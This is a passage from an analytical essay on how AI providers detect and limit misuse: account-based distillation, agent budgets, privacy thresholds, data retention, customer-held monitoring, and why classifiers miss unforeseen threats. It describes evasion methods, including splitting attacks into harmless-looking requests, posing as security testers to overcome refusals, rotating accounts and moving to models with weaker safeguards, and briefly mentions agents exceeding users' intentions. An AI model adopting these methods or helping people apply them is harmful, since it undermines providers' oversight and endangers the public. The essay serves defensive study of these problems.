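If each account costs $5, allows 1,000 exchanges a day and is banned after 30 days, the accounts needed for 3 million exchanges a day cost $500 a day, a trivial sum for a large company. Cutting the limit to 100 would raise the cost to $5,000 a day but would also inconvenience every honest heavy user. Keeping the limit at 1,000 and banning accounts after one day would raise it to $15,000. If an identity check also raised the price of an account to $100, the cost would be $300,000 a day. These prices are invented, but making accounts expensive and short-lived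 seems a better use of effort than lowering everyone's limit.

Anthropic's systems can demand proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and the company bans accounts that fail to provide it. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company has banned some accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. But after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Identity checks can also fail when attackers steal a legitimate business's credentials and benefit from the trust it has earned, or when they hide behind another company. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to itself.

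The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with unusually high use, because distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. These checks could catch careless distillers, but they would also flag an honest customer who signs up to run an agent all day. They would probably miss accounts that average 13 requests a day, which a provider can find only by linking them together.

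Providers can vary what an account may do, as well as how much. On several models, Anthropic stopped new API accounts (those that connect their own software to Claude) from editing the context around the model's recorded reasoning, because distillers use such edits to extract that reasoning. Established accounts could still make these edits, which have legitimate uses. On two later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction covers every API account, including established ones.

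### Counting requests when the reasoning is what matters

The number of requests is a poor measure of what the requester gains. Some of the traffic in Anthropic's distillation cases came from real people with ordinary questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's use of Claude from data vendors. A per-account limit could do little to stop the collection of those transcripts, because the people who generated them were not distilling anything.

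LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that ordinary outputs are available to anyone with an account. Distillers especially want the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows a smaller model how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Developers have responded by hiding this reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training.

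These changes appear to have worked better than request limits alone. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, added a two-stage classifier, and used bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers. Because Anthropic introduced several measures, the overall reduction doesn't show how much the caps contributed. The figures come from the company's own evaluations, and Clubic reports that Anthropic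 doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

A large percentage reduction might still leave enough data to be useful. If the same reduction applied to exchanges, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still collect between 1.5 million and 15 million. The upper figure is close to the total Anthropic reported for three companies in February. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

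Charging for blocked requests makes attackers pay for failed attempts. With a success rate of 0.001, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once, so a hypothetical charge of two cents per blocked request would make the first success cost about $20. That is a small expense for a company that reuses a successful technique, and if an attacker uses a stolen card, the card's owner pays. Some honest customers also pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake, although it puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%.

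Restrictions at one company can also send distillers elsewhere. Zhipu tried to extract cyber-security skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A distiller can therefore add together the usage that several companies allow, much as it can with several accounts.

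### When one answer is enough

Volume limits can't prevent a harm that needs only one good answer, because any cap that leaves the service usable allows at least one request. Anthropic describes an example among the biology cases in its September report. One account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One customer spent about an hour drafting an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The research had both medical and harmful uses, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the applicant wanted a weapon. The relay's total traffic was conspicuously high, but a limit strict enough to stop an hour of drafting would also stop most office work.

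Slower projects can also fit within a limit. OpenAI thinks a biological weapon might take months of questions, but someone who asked 20 a day for three months would send about 1,800 requests, which the example bucket would allow in under three hours.

For this kind of harm, who the user is matters more than how much they use. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. That is sensible for requests whose wording doesn't reveal their purpose, but verifying the user's identity doesn't reveal it either. Some of the researchers in Anthropic's cases worked on state-supported programmes, so checking only professional credentials might have admitted them.

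### Budgets for agents

Agents make it harder to choose what a usage limit should count. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks which overload agent systems often increase the computing resources each request uses rather than the number of requests. A malicious prompt can make an agent reason at great length or use tools repeatedly. If an ordinary question uses 1,000 tokens and a runaway task uses 2 million, the task uses as many tokens as 2,000 questions, but a request counter records it as one request.

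Adaptive budgets instead track an agent's tokens, running time and calls to other software, and slow or stop the agent when it exceeds its allowance. If an agent normally uses 20,000 tokens to process an invoice, the system might slow it at 40,000 and stop it at 60,000. Lazer and colleagues find that such controls keep services available but reduce the quality of the output and need careful tuning. A circuit breaker, which halts runaway generation, protects the service but leaves the task unfinished.

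The survey concludes that existing defences "remain reactive and workload specific". A budget takes effect only after an agent has consumed too much, so it would not stop the invoice agent from paying a fraudster on its third step. A budget tuned to invoices would also halt a coding agent partway through a normal job. Letting the system learn each agent's usual consumption helps with the tuning, but it also lets a patient abuser raise the limit. If the system accepts 20% more than last week's average, use can double in four weeks without exceeding the budget.

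Budgets also require a reliable way to identify whose usage is being counted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets any client program register itself and obtain credentials. South calls the resulting anonymous clients a critical security flaw. They would also weaken any per-client quota, since a program that had used up its quota could register again. Tying quotas to a verified person or company would help, though Lazer and colleagues note that it adds administrative work. An agent may also delegate parts of its task to other agents. If each of ten helpers received a fresh budget, the original agent could use ten times its allowance without any helper exceeding its own.

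## What do privacy thresholds protect, and what do they hide?

A provider can find an abuser who spreads work thinly over many accounts only by comparing those accounts' records. Privacy thresholds restrict such comparisons by setting how many users must share a pattern before an analyst may see it, how exact a statistic may be, and how long a conversation stays on file. They mostly protect people who have done nothing wrong, but they can also hide the few abusers among them.

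### Minimum group sizes

The standard version of a minimum group size comes from work on medical records. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that arranged health insurance for state employees gave researchers a copy of their medical records and sold another to industry. It had removed the names but left each patient's postcode, sex and date of birth. In *k-Anonymity* (2002), Latanya Sweeney describes buying the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and finding the same details listed with names. Six voters shared the state governor's date of birth, three were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode, so the three details together identified his medical record.

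Sweeney calls such details quasi-identifiers, because they identify people in combination. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* rows. For *k* = 50, a publisher might replace dates of birth with decades of birth and postcodes with counties until each combination covered at least 50 patients. Anyone who looked up the governor would then find at least 50 matching records. The same idea applies to statistics when a rule lets analysts see a pattern of chatbot use only if at least 50 users share it.

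The protection depends on the publisher listing in advance which details an outsider could look up elsewhere, and that list can be hard to write. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov pointed out in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008) that few people have rated the same handful of films at about the same times, so even film ratings can identify someone. Anyone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates to within two weeks could pick out the right record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. The researchers compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on IMDb, a film website, and found two very strong matches.

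The study didn't break *k*-anonymity directly, because Netflix hadn't applied it. To do so, the company would have had to decide which of almost 18,000 films an outsider might know a subscriber had rated. If every film counted as a quasi-identifier, hardly any two rows would match, and merging them into groups of 50 would destroy most of the information the contest needed. If only some films counted, subscribers would be safe only as long as nobody knew their opinions of the others.

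An outsider can also get round a minimum group size by combining two permitted answers. Suppose 60 employees of a company use a chatbot, and a dashboard reports any statistic that covers at least 50 people. It shows that 12 of the 60 asked about depression. A second query covers the 59 employees other than the newest recruit and returns 11. Both groups are large enough to report, but the difference between the two counts reveals that the recruit asked about depression.

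### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues avoided the need for a list in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Instead of predicting what an outsider might know, they limited how much any one person's data could affect what is published. Researchers now call this differential privacy. Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns an answer that is partly random. *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and every set *S* of possible answers,

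Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With *ε* = 0.1, exp(*ε*) is about 1.105, so changing one person's data can make any answer at most 10.5% more likely. Suppose a nosy colleague already knows what the other 59 employees asked and thinks the recruit is as likely as not to have asked about depression. After seeing a statistic published with *ε* = 0.1, the colleague could raise that estimate to at most 52.5%, even by combining the statistic with outside data such as a voter roll or a film website.

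The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/*ε* is enough. At *ε* = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. The dashboard might report the 12 employees as 3 or 25. This much noise makes the figure nearly useless for a group of 60, but it would hardly matter in a survey of a million people.

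Each further answer reveals a little more. An analyst who asked for the same count 100 times could average the replies and reduce the standard deviation to 1.4, but the values of *ε* would add up to 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000. Someone therefore has to set a privacy budget, the total *ε* at which the system stops answering.

Differential privacy thus means the designer doesn't have to guess what outsiders already know, but the designer still has to choose *ε* and decide what counts as one person. If the software treats each account as a person, someone with ten accounts gets a weaker guarantee, with *ε* = 1 instead of 0.1. The guarantee also covers only what the procedure publishes, so it doesn't protect the original conversations from an employee or a thief who can open them.

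### How small groups disappear

Noise that hides an innocent employee also hides a small group of abusers. Suppose a provider counts the accounts that show a suspicious pattern and adds differential privacy noise to the total before any analyst sees it. The provider sets the alarm threshold so that noise alone would trigger it only once in 1,000 counts. With *ε* = 0.1, the threshold has to be about 62 accounts, and with *ε* = 1, about 6.

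| Abusive accounts | Chance of an alarm, *ε* = 0.1 | Chance of an alarm, *ε* = 1 | Visible with a minimum group of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | No |
| 50 | 15% | almost 100% | Yes |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | Yes |
| 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% | Yes |

At *ε* = 0.1, five abusive accounts are almost impossible to distinguish from none, while 500 are obvious. A new kind of misuse usually starts small, because somebody has to try it before others copy it. A group of five accounts that doubled every week would take a little over three weeks to reach 50 and a little over four to reach 100. By then, the provider would have missed the period when the misuse was easiest to contain. Some dangerous projects, such as the orthopoxvirus grant application, never spread to more accounts.

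A better algorithm can't fully resolve this conflict. Differential privacy prevents any single account from making much difference to the result, so it hides the accounts that enforcement needs to find. Companies therefore relax the threshold when they look for abuse. Anthropic applies minimum group sizes when it uses Clio, a tool for analysing conversations in bulk, for research. But according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a small number of authorised staff can trace the results of a separate safety version back to individual accounts.

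### Retention periods

Deleting conversations protects users more simply, because nobody can leak or misread a record that no longer exists. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor API abuse for up to 30 days by default. Companies with sensitive data often negotiate zero data retention instead. *API and data retention* explains that, under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after it returns the reply.

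Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. Because some features need storage to work, it also keeps batches of requests for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. After written notice, it may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then store and read whatever its classifiers flag.

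A retention period limits which events a provider can connect. If someone carries out a project in five steps, a fortnight apart, a 30-day archive never holds more than three of them at once, and a provider with zero retention holds none. Saved classifier scores help only if the classifier found the individual requests suspicious. Unanticipated misuse may have scored low, and the provider can't rescore deleted conversations once it learns what to look for. Retention is therefore especially valuable against unforeseen threats, since it lets a provider search past traffic with knowledge it didn't have at the time.

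Anthropic made a version of this argument when it changed its policy to require 30 days of data retention on its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for customers who previously had none. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when classifiers examine many requests together. Stolen passwords and access keys are another example, because a thief using a bank's key may send requests that each look ordinary, and only a change from the bank's normal behaviour reveals the theft.

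The argument supports keeping data for some period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic never explained why the period should be 30 days. Anthropic wrote that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Many customers accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. A law firm may have to control who sees privileged documents, and a drug company may have to control who sees safety reports. Letting Anthropic hold such data would also have meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts.

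### Monitoring data that the customer holds

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to keep monitoring while no longer holding the data. The company announced it in September 2026 and opened a public beta to eligible customers on 23 November. Each customer stores the data in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. The stored records can include prompts, replies and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

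Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer must still keep these records for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the records for 15 minutes at a time. The software looks for patterns across requests that suggest serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the whole system and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

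When a scan finds a possible threat, the software creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The customer's security staff investigate and decide what to do. Anthropic receives an alert too, but its employees can't open the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

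Accounts differ on how much the customer's staff can read. Abdullahi writes that they review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Exame, citing the product's documentation, reports that the records are stored in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both could be right if the staff look up the conversations in their own separate logs. In that case, a company with poor logs would have little to check an alert against.

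OpenAI is building a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company sees only the category and severity of an alert, even when deciding whether to act against the customer. A customer that appeals can choose to share the conversation. OpenAI is also testing a stricter design that would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its computers process them.

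EFS has not been shown to catch much misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives no detection or false-positive rate. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't said how much traffic the system analyses at once. The archive covers 30 days, but each scan may cover less. Anthropic says human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. With EFS, the customer's staff do this review. They know the business better than Anthropic does but have probably seen far fewer attacks.

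The division of labour works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen has good reason to investigate an alert. If the customer is the abuser, it learns from the alert that its misuse has been detected, and Anthropic has to decide how to respond based on a category and a few identifiers. Eligibility checks should keep out most such customers, though a shell company like MiniMax's might pass them. Anthropic also doesn't say in its announcement whether a scan can compare records across customers. If it can't, a campaign that lightly uses keys stolen from 20 companies could look minor in each company's archive.

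Misuse that nobody has anticipated is harder to handle. A Safety Case assigns an alert to a category of harm that someone has defined beforehand. If the software puts a new kind of misuse in the nearest existing category, Anthropic's analysts can't read the conversation to discover the mistake, and the company can't train its classifiers on it. The customer could volunteer an account of what happened, but it may not want to publicise a breach. EFS therefore protects customers partly by cutting off one of the developer's sources of information about new threats, which is a real loss even if the tradeoff is reasonable for a hospital or a law firm.

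EFS also offers less privacy than Anthropic's marketing suggests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises "complete privacy", the same as zero data retention. But zero retention leaves no copy of most conversations to steal, while EFS keeps 30 days of prompts and replies in an archive that software reads. On Anthropic's own platform, the protection covers requests sent through the main Messages API but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions with hosted agents. EFS is still much more private than handing the archive to Anthropic, though somewhat less private than having no archive.

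In September, Anthropic allowed eligible organisations to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until EFS was ready. It therefore had no stored records of their use, although it had described such records as necessary for catching the most sophisticated misuse. Anthropic may have judged these organisations unlikely to cause harm, but the exception shows that commercial pressure can change a privacy threshold as well as a usage limit.

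### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties advocates object to broad monitoring because it searches everyone to find a few people misusing the system. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, divorces and political doubts, often in more detail than they would give a search engine. A misuse detector has to process all of these conversations, and when misuse is rare, most of the ones it flags are innocent. If a company keeps flagged conversations for two years, most of the people whose records it keeps longest will have been flagged by mistake.

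Monitoring can also change what people dare to ask. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US government surveillance. Traffic fell abruptly afterwards, although reading the articles was legal. A company's misuse scan is less threatening than government surveillance, so its effect may not be as large. But a chatbot user has given the company a name and a payment card, and a nurse worried about a false flag might well decide not to ask about lethal doses.

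Stored records can be used for purposes that nobody had in mind when a company collected them, and a court, a new law or a new owner can override a promise to delete them after 30 days. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, since there was nothing to preserve.

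The developers reply that they can monitor conversations without letting people browse them. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations it retains under the 30-day policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. The company says it deletes unflagged data automatically and doesn't train on it without permission. OpenAI argues that context from several interactions helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse, which could spare some innocent users a false accusation. Monitoring can also protect the customer being monitored, for example when a thief is using that customer's key.

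These measures guard well against a curious employee at the developer, and EFS strengthens them by removing the developer's reviewers altogether. They are weaker against legal demands. EFS puts the archive beyond Anthropic's reach, but a court could order the customer, which controls the keys, to produce it. Moving review to the customer also gives employers another way to watch their staff. Anthropic presents this as an extension of companies' existing monitoring for insider threats. An employee who asks Claude how to report the company's misconduct should not trigger an alert about serious misuse, but a false alarm would go to the employer.

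The new protections also don't cover everyone. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security describes them as a self-selected group of large buyers. A bank that uses EFS can insist that only its own staff review its conversations. People with personal Claude accounts can't use EFS, even when they ask about a medical diagnosis, and Anthropic already retained their conversations before it changed the rules for businesses.

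## Why do threats nobody anticipated get through?

Developers design and test a soft guardrail against the threats they foresee, so its measured accuracy describes how well it handles those threats. But abusers keep looking for what the guardrail misses, and each new model can help with tasks that earlier models couldn't. Future misuse may therefore differ from the misuse in the test, and the measured accuracy may not apply to it.

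The argument shows only that accuracy may fall. A classifier trained on fraudulent emails about bank accounts might also recognise fraudulent emails about parcel deliveries, and only testing can show how far it generalises. Still, a good score on foreseen misuse is weak evidence of how well a classifier will detect unforeseen misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) makes a similar point about eight ways in which Anthropic thinks a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Defences against all eight are little evidence of protection against a ninth, unless the designers built those defences without considering the eight and then used the eight to test them.

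Anthropic's biology safeguards show how new capabilities can make a reasonable threat model outdated. According to Anthropic, tests in 2025 showed that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company therefore aimed its safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It can't give the same assurance about its 2026 models, so it now also has to worry about experts, whom it largely ignored when designing the older safeguards.

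### Unfamiliar inputs

Computer vision researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer, Anderson de Rezende Rocha and colleagues pointed out that almost all tests of image classifiers used only classes seen in training. A program trained on cats and dogs would be tested only on cats and dogs, but in real use someone might show it a fox. The researchers called the usual test closed-set recognition and the realistic one open-set recognition.

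They also proposed a measure of how open a test is. If a classifier must recognise all *N* of its training classes, and the test contains *M* classes including those *N*, then

openness = 1 − √(2*N* / (*N* + *M*)).

When a classifier is trained on ten classes and tested on the same ten, openness is 0. Adding 20 unfamiliar classes to the test raises it to about 0.29. A developer can't calculate this figure for misuse, because nobody knows how many kinds of misuse exist.

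Unfamiliar inputs cause trouble because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to a known class, even when the input is far from any training example. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a fox as one or the other, and may do so with great confidence. Scheirer and colleagues reduced this risk by confining a class to a slab of space around its known examples, so the classifier could reject inputs on either side.

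A misuse classifier usually has two labels, harmful and harmless, so its designers have to decide which label unfamiliar requests should get. If they label only requests that closely resemble known misuse as harmful, new misuse gets through. They can instead label everything that doesn't closely resemble ordinary use as harmful, but then the classifier flags anything odd, including questions from beekeepers, historians of poisoning and people who write in rare languages. A third label, "unfamiliar", avoids this choice, but someone still has to work out which of those requests are dangerous.

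### Signatures and anomalies

People who defend computer networks have struggled with the same choice for decades. A signature detector compares network traffic with patterns taken from known attacks. It raises relatively few false alarms, but it misses attacks that nobody has written a signature for. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it, so it can in principle catch new attacks.

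Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research on them. They found that normal traffic varies enormously, false alarms take up analysts' time, good training data is scarce, and sound tests are hard to design. Detectors also flag activity as unusual without showing whether it is malicious. They concluded that machine learning is better at finding variations on known activity than at finding new kinds of attack.

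An anomaly detector would raise many false alarms on a large chatbot. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and the detector flags the strangest 0.1%, or 10,000. If 20 of the day's conversations involve a new kind of misuse and the detector catches them all, they still make up only 0.2% of the flagged conversations, so a reviewer has to read about 500 to find each one.

Signatures have a different weakness, which is that attackers can change their malware to evade them, and AI can make this worse. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. New signatures used to slow attackers down because people had to rework their tools by hand. Anthropic suggests that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now adapt faster than defenders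 can write and distribute new signatures.

A trained misuse classifier is more flexible than a list of signatures, since it can recognise a familiar request in new words. But it learned what misuse looks like from labelled examples, so Sommer and Paxson's warning still applies. Their work predates modern language models, whose much greater general knowledge may help with some unfamiliar cases.

### How an average hides the gap

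Overall recall is an average across different kinds of misuse, so a classifier can miss nearly all of one kind and still look good. Suppose it catches 80% of known misuse but only 10% of a new kind that makes up 5% of harmful cases. Its overall recall is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10% = 76.5%.

| New kind's share of harmful cases | Overall recall | New-kind cases missed per 1,000 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
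| 0% | 80% | 0 |
| 5% | 76.5% | 45 |
| 20% | 66% | 180 |
| 50% | 45% | 450 |

A developer might not notice recall falling from 80% to 76.5%. In a random sample of 200 harmful cases, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a fall of 3.5 points could be due to chance. Usually the developer would see no fall at all, because measured recall would stay at 80% on a test set that contains only known misuse, however common the new kind became.

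Attackers also switch to kinds of misuse that the classifier is worse at catching. Suppose 95 of 100 abusers try a known kind of misuse and five try the new kind. The classifier stops 76 of the 95. If half of those 76 switch to the new kind and everyone else continues as before, the new kind accounts for 43 of the next 100 attempts. Overall recall falls to about 50%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

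Counting every case equally also hides differences in harm. If the known misuse is mostly spam and the new kind is sabotage of a water supply, the 45 missed cases in the second row matter far more than the 190 pieces of spam that got through.

### Harmful projects made of harmless-looking parts

A threat is unanticipated if the guardrail's design left it out, even if someone elsewhere had foreseen it. The design may have missed how the threat is arranged, who carries it out, where it occurs, what harm it does or how it is worded. For example, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that a person could divide a forbidden task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. A classifier that scores each exchange separately can miss a divided task even if its designers have read about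 the method.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group relied on splitting each attack into small technical tasks, which its software gave to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to be employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

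Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long it ran undetected. At its peak the group made several requests a second, far faster than a person could work. A slower operation might have been harder to notice.

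Dividing a task into several requests works so well against a classifier that checks one request at a time because each request alone can be weak evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers make a certain type of request twice as often as other users do. One such request raises the odds that its sender is an attacker only from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which would justify almost no action. But if one account makes 20 requests, each of a different type that is twice as common among attackers, the odds double 20 times, rising about a millionfold to roughly 100 to 1 in favour of an attacker.

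That calculation assumes that the requests are independent evidence. But a professional hired to test a bank's security might make all 20 for good reasons, and the operators in the 2025 campaign claimed to be such professionals. Looking at an account's requests together therefore helps a great deal against ordinary cover stories, but much less against one that explains the whole pattern.

Other companies have seen both methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who asked its models directly for malicious code and were refused. They instead obtained pieces of code that were harmless in themselves, and OpenAI thought they probably assembled the pieces elsewhere. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked user whom Gemini refused to help until the user claimed to be taking part in a security competition.

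Attackers kept using the method after it was publicised. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers activity disrupted after November 2025, describes a group based in the Chinese city of Changsha that targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the group's reconnaissance among many other agents working in parallel, and saved notes allowed a later session to resume the work. The group extracted students' personal data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a South-East Asian government agency. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. The report doesn't state how long the operation lasted or what led to its detection, and it doesn't describe the individual requests as harmless-looking.

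A separate Iranian case in the same report shows this more clearly. An operator building tools to spy on people in Iran split projects into web-development requests that were each benign. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the operator spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Someone who tested only the openly malicious requests would have reported a 90% refusal rate and missed the weaker performance across smaller sessions.

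In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. A classifier couldn't detect from any one exchange that the customer believed the persona was a real person and was paying to keep talking.

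Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on a technique new to defenders. The intruders used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, but AI let a few people attack many more organisations at once. A classifier trained to recognise each technique would have had the right targets, but would often have examined too small a part of the conversation.

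### Users the threat model left out

The biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved working scientists rather than the novices the company's older safeguards were meant to stop. The scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

One researcher built a catalogue of molecules from animal venoms and a system for generating improved versions. The stated aim was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also contained starting points for substances that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because its designers built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on where people may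 use Claude. The classifier had worked as designed, so measuring its recall against its original purpose would not have revealed the problem.

The safeguards did better against a danger that had been anticipated, even when the user was unexpected. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals. All the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on its stronger models block such work. Anthropic judges that the two models gave limited help, mostly clerical.

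In another case, in May 2026, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and discovered an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. The company banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developer also rerouted sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic's classifier would record fewer dangerous requests after that change, even though the scientists were still making them.

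It's much less clear that any of these scientists were trying to build a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly to protect them, so outsiders can't check its judgement. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are strong evidence that the older threat model left out experts, but they do little to show that the classifier missed a weapons programme.

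In computer security, an unexpected attacker may be less skilled than the threat model assumes. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling AI-generated ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. A year later, the company concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Safeguards that focus mainly on users who seem expert could miss such people.

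The user may also not be the account holder. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking political activist used Claude to attack European parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

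### Places the guardrail didn't cover

A classifier can't catch threats in traffic that never reaches it. Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply people who converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on these human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

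The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, which left no records that reviewers could later search for flagged conversations. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable threat actors in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

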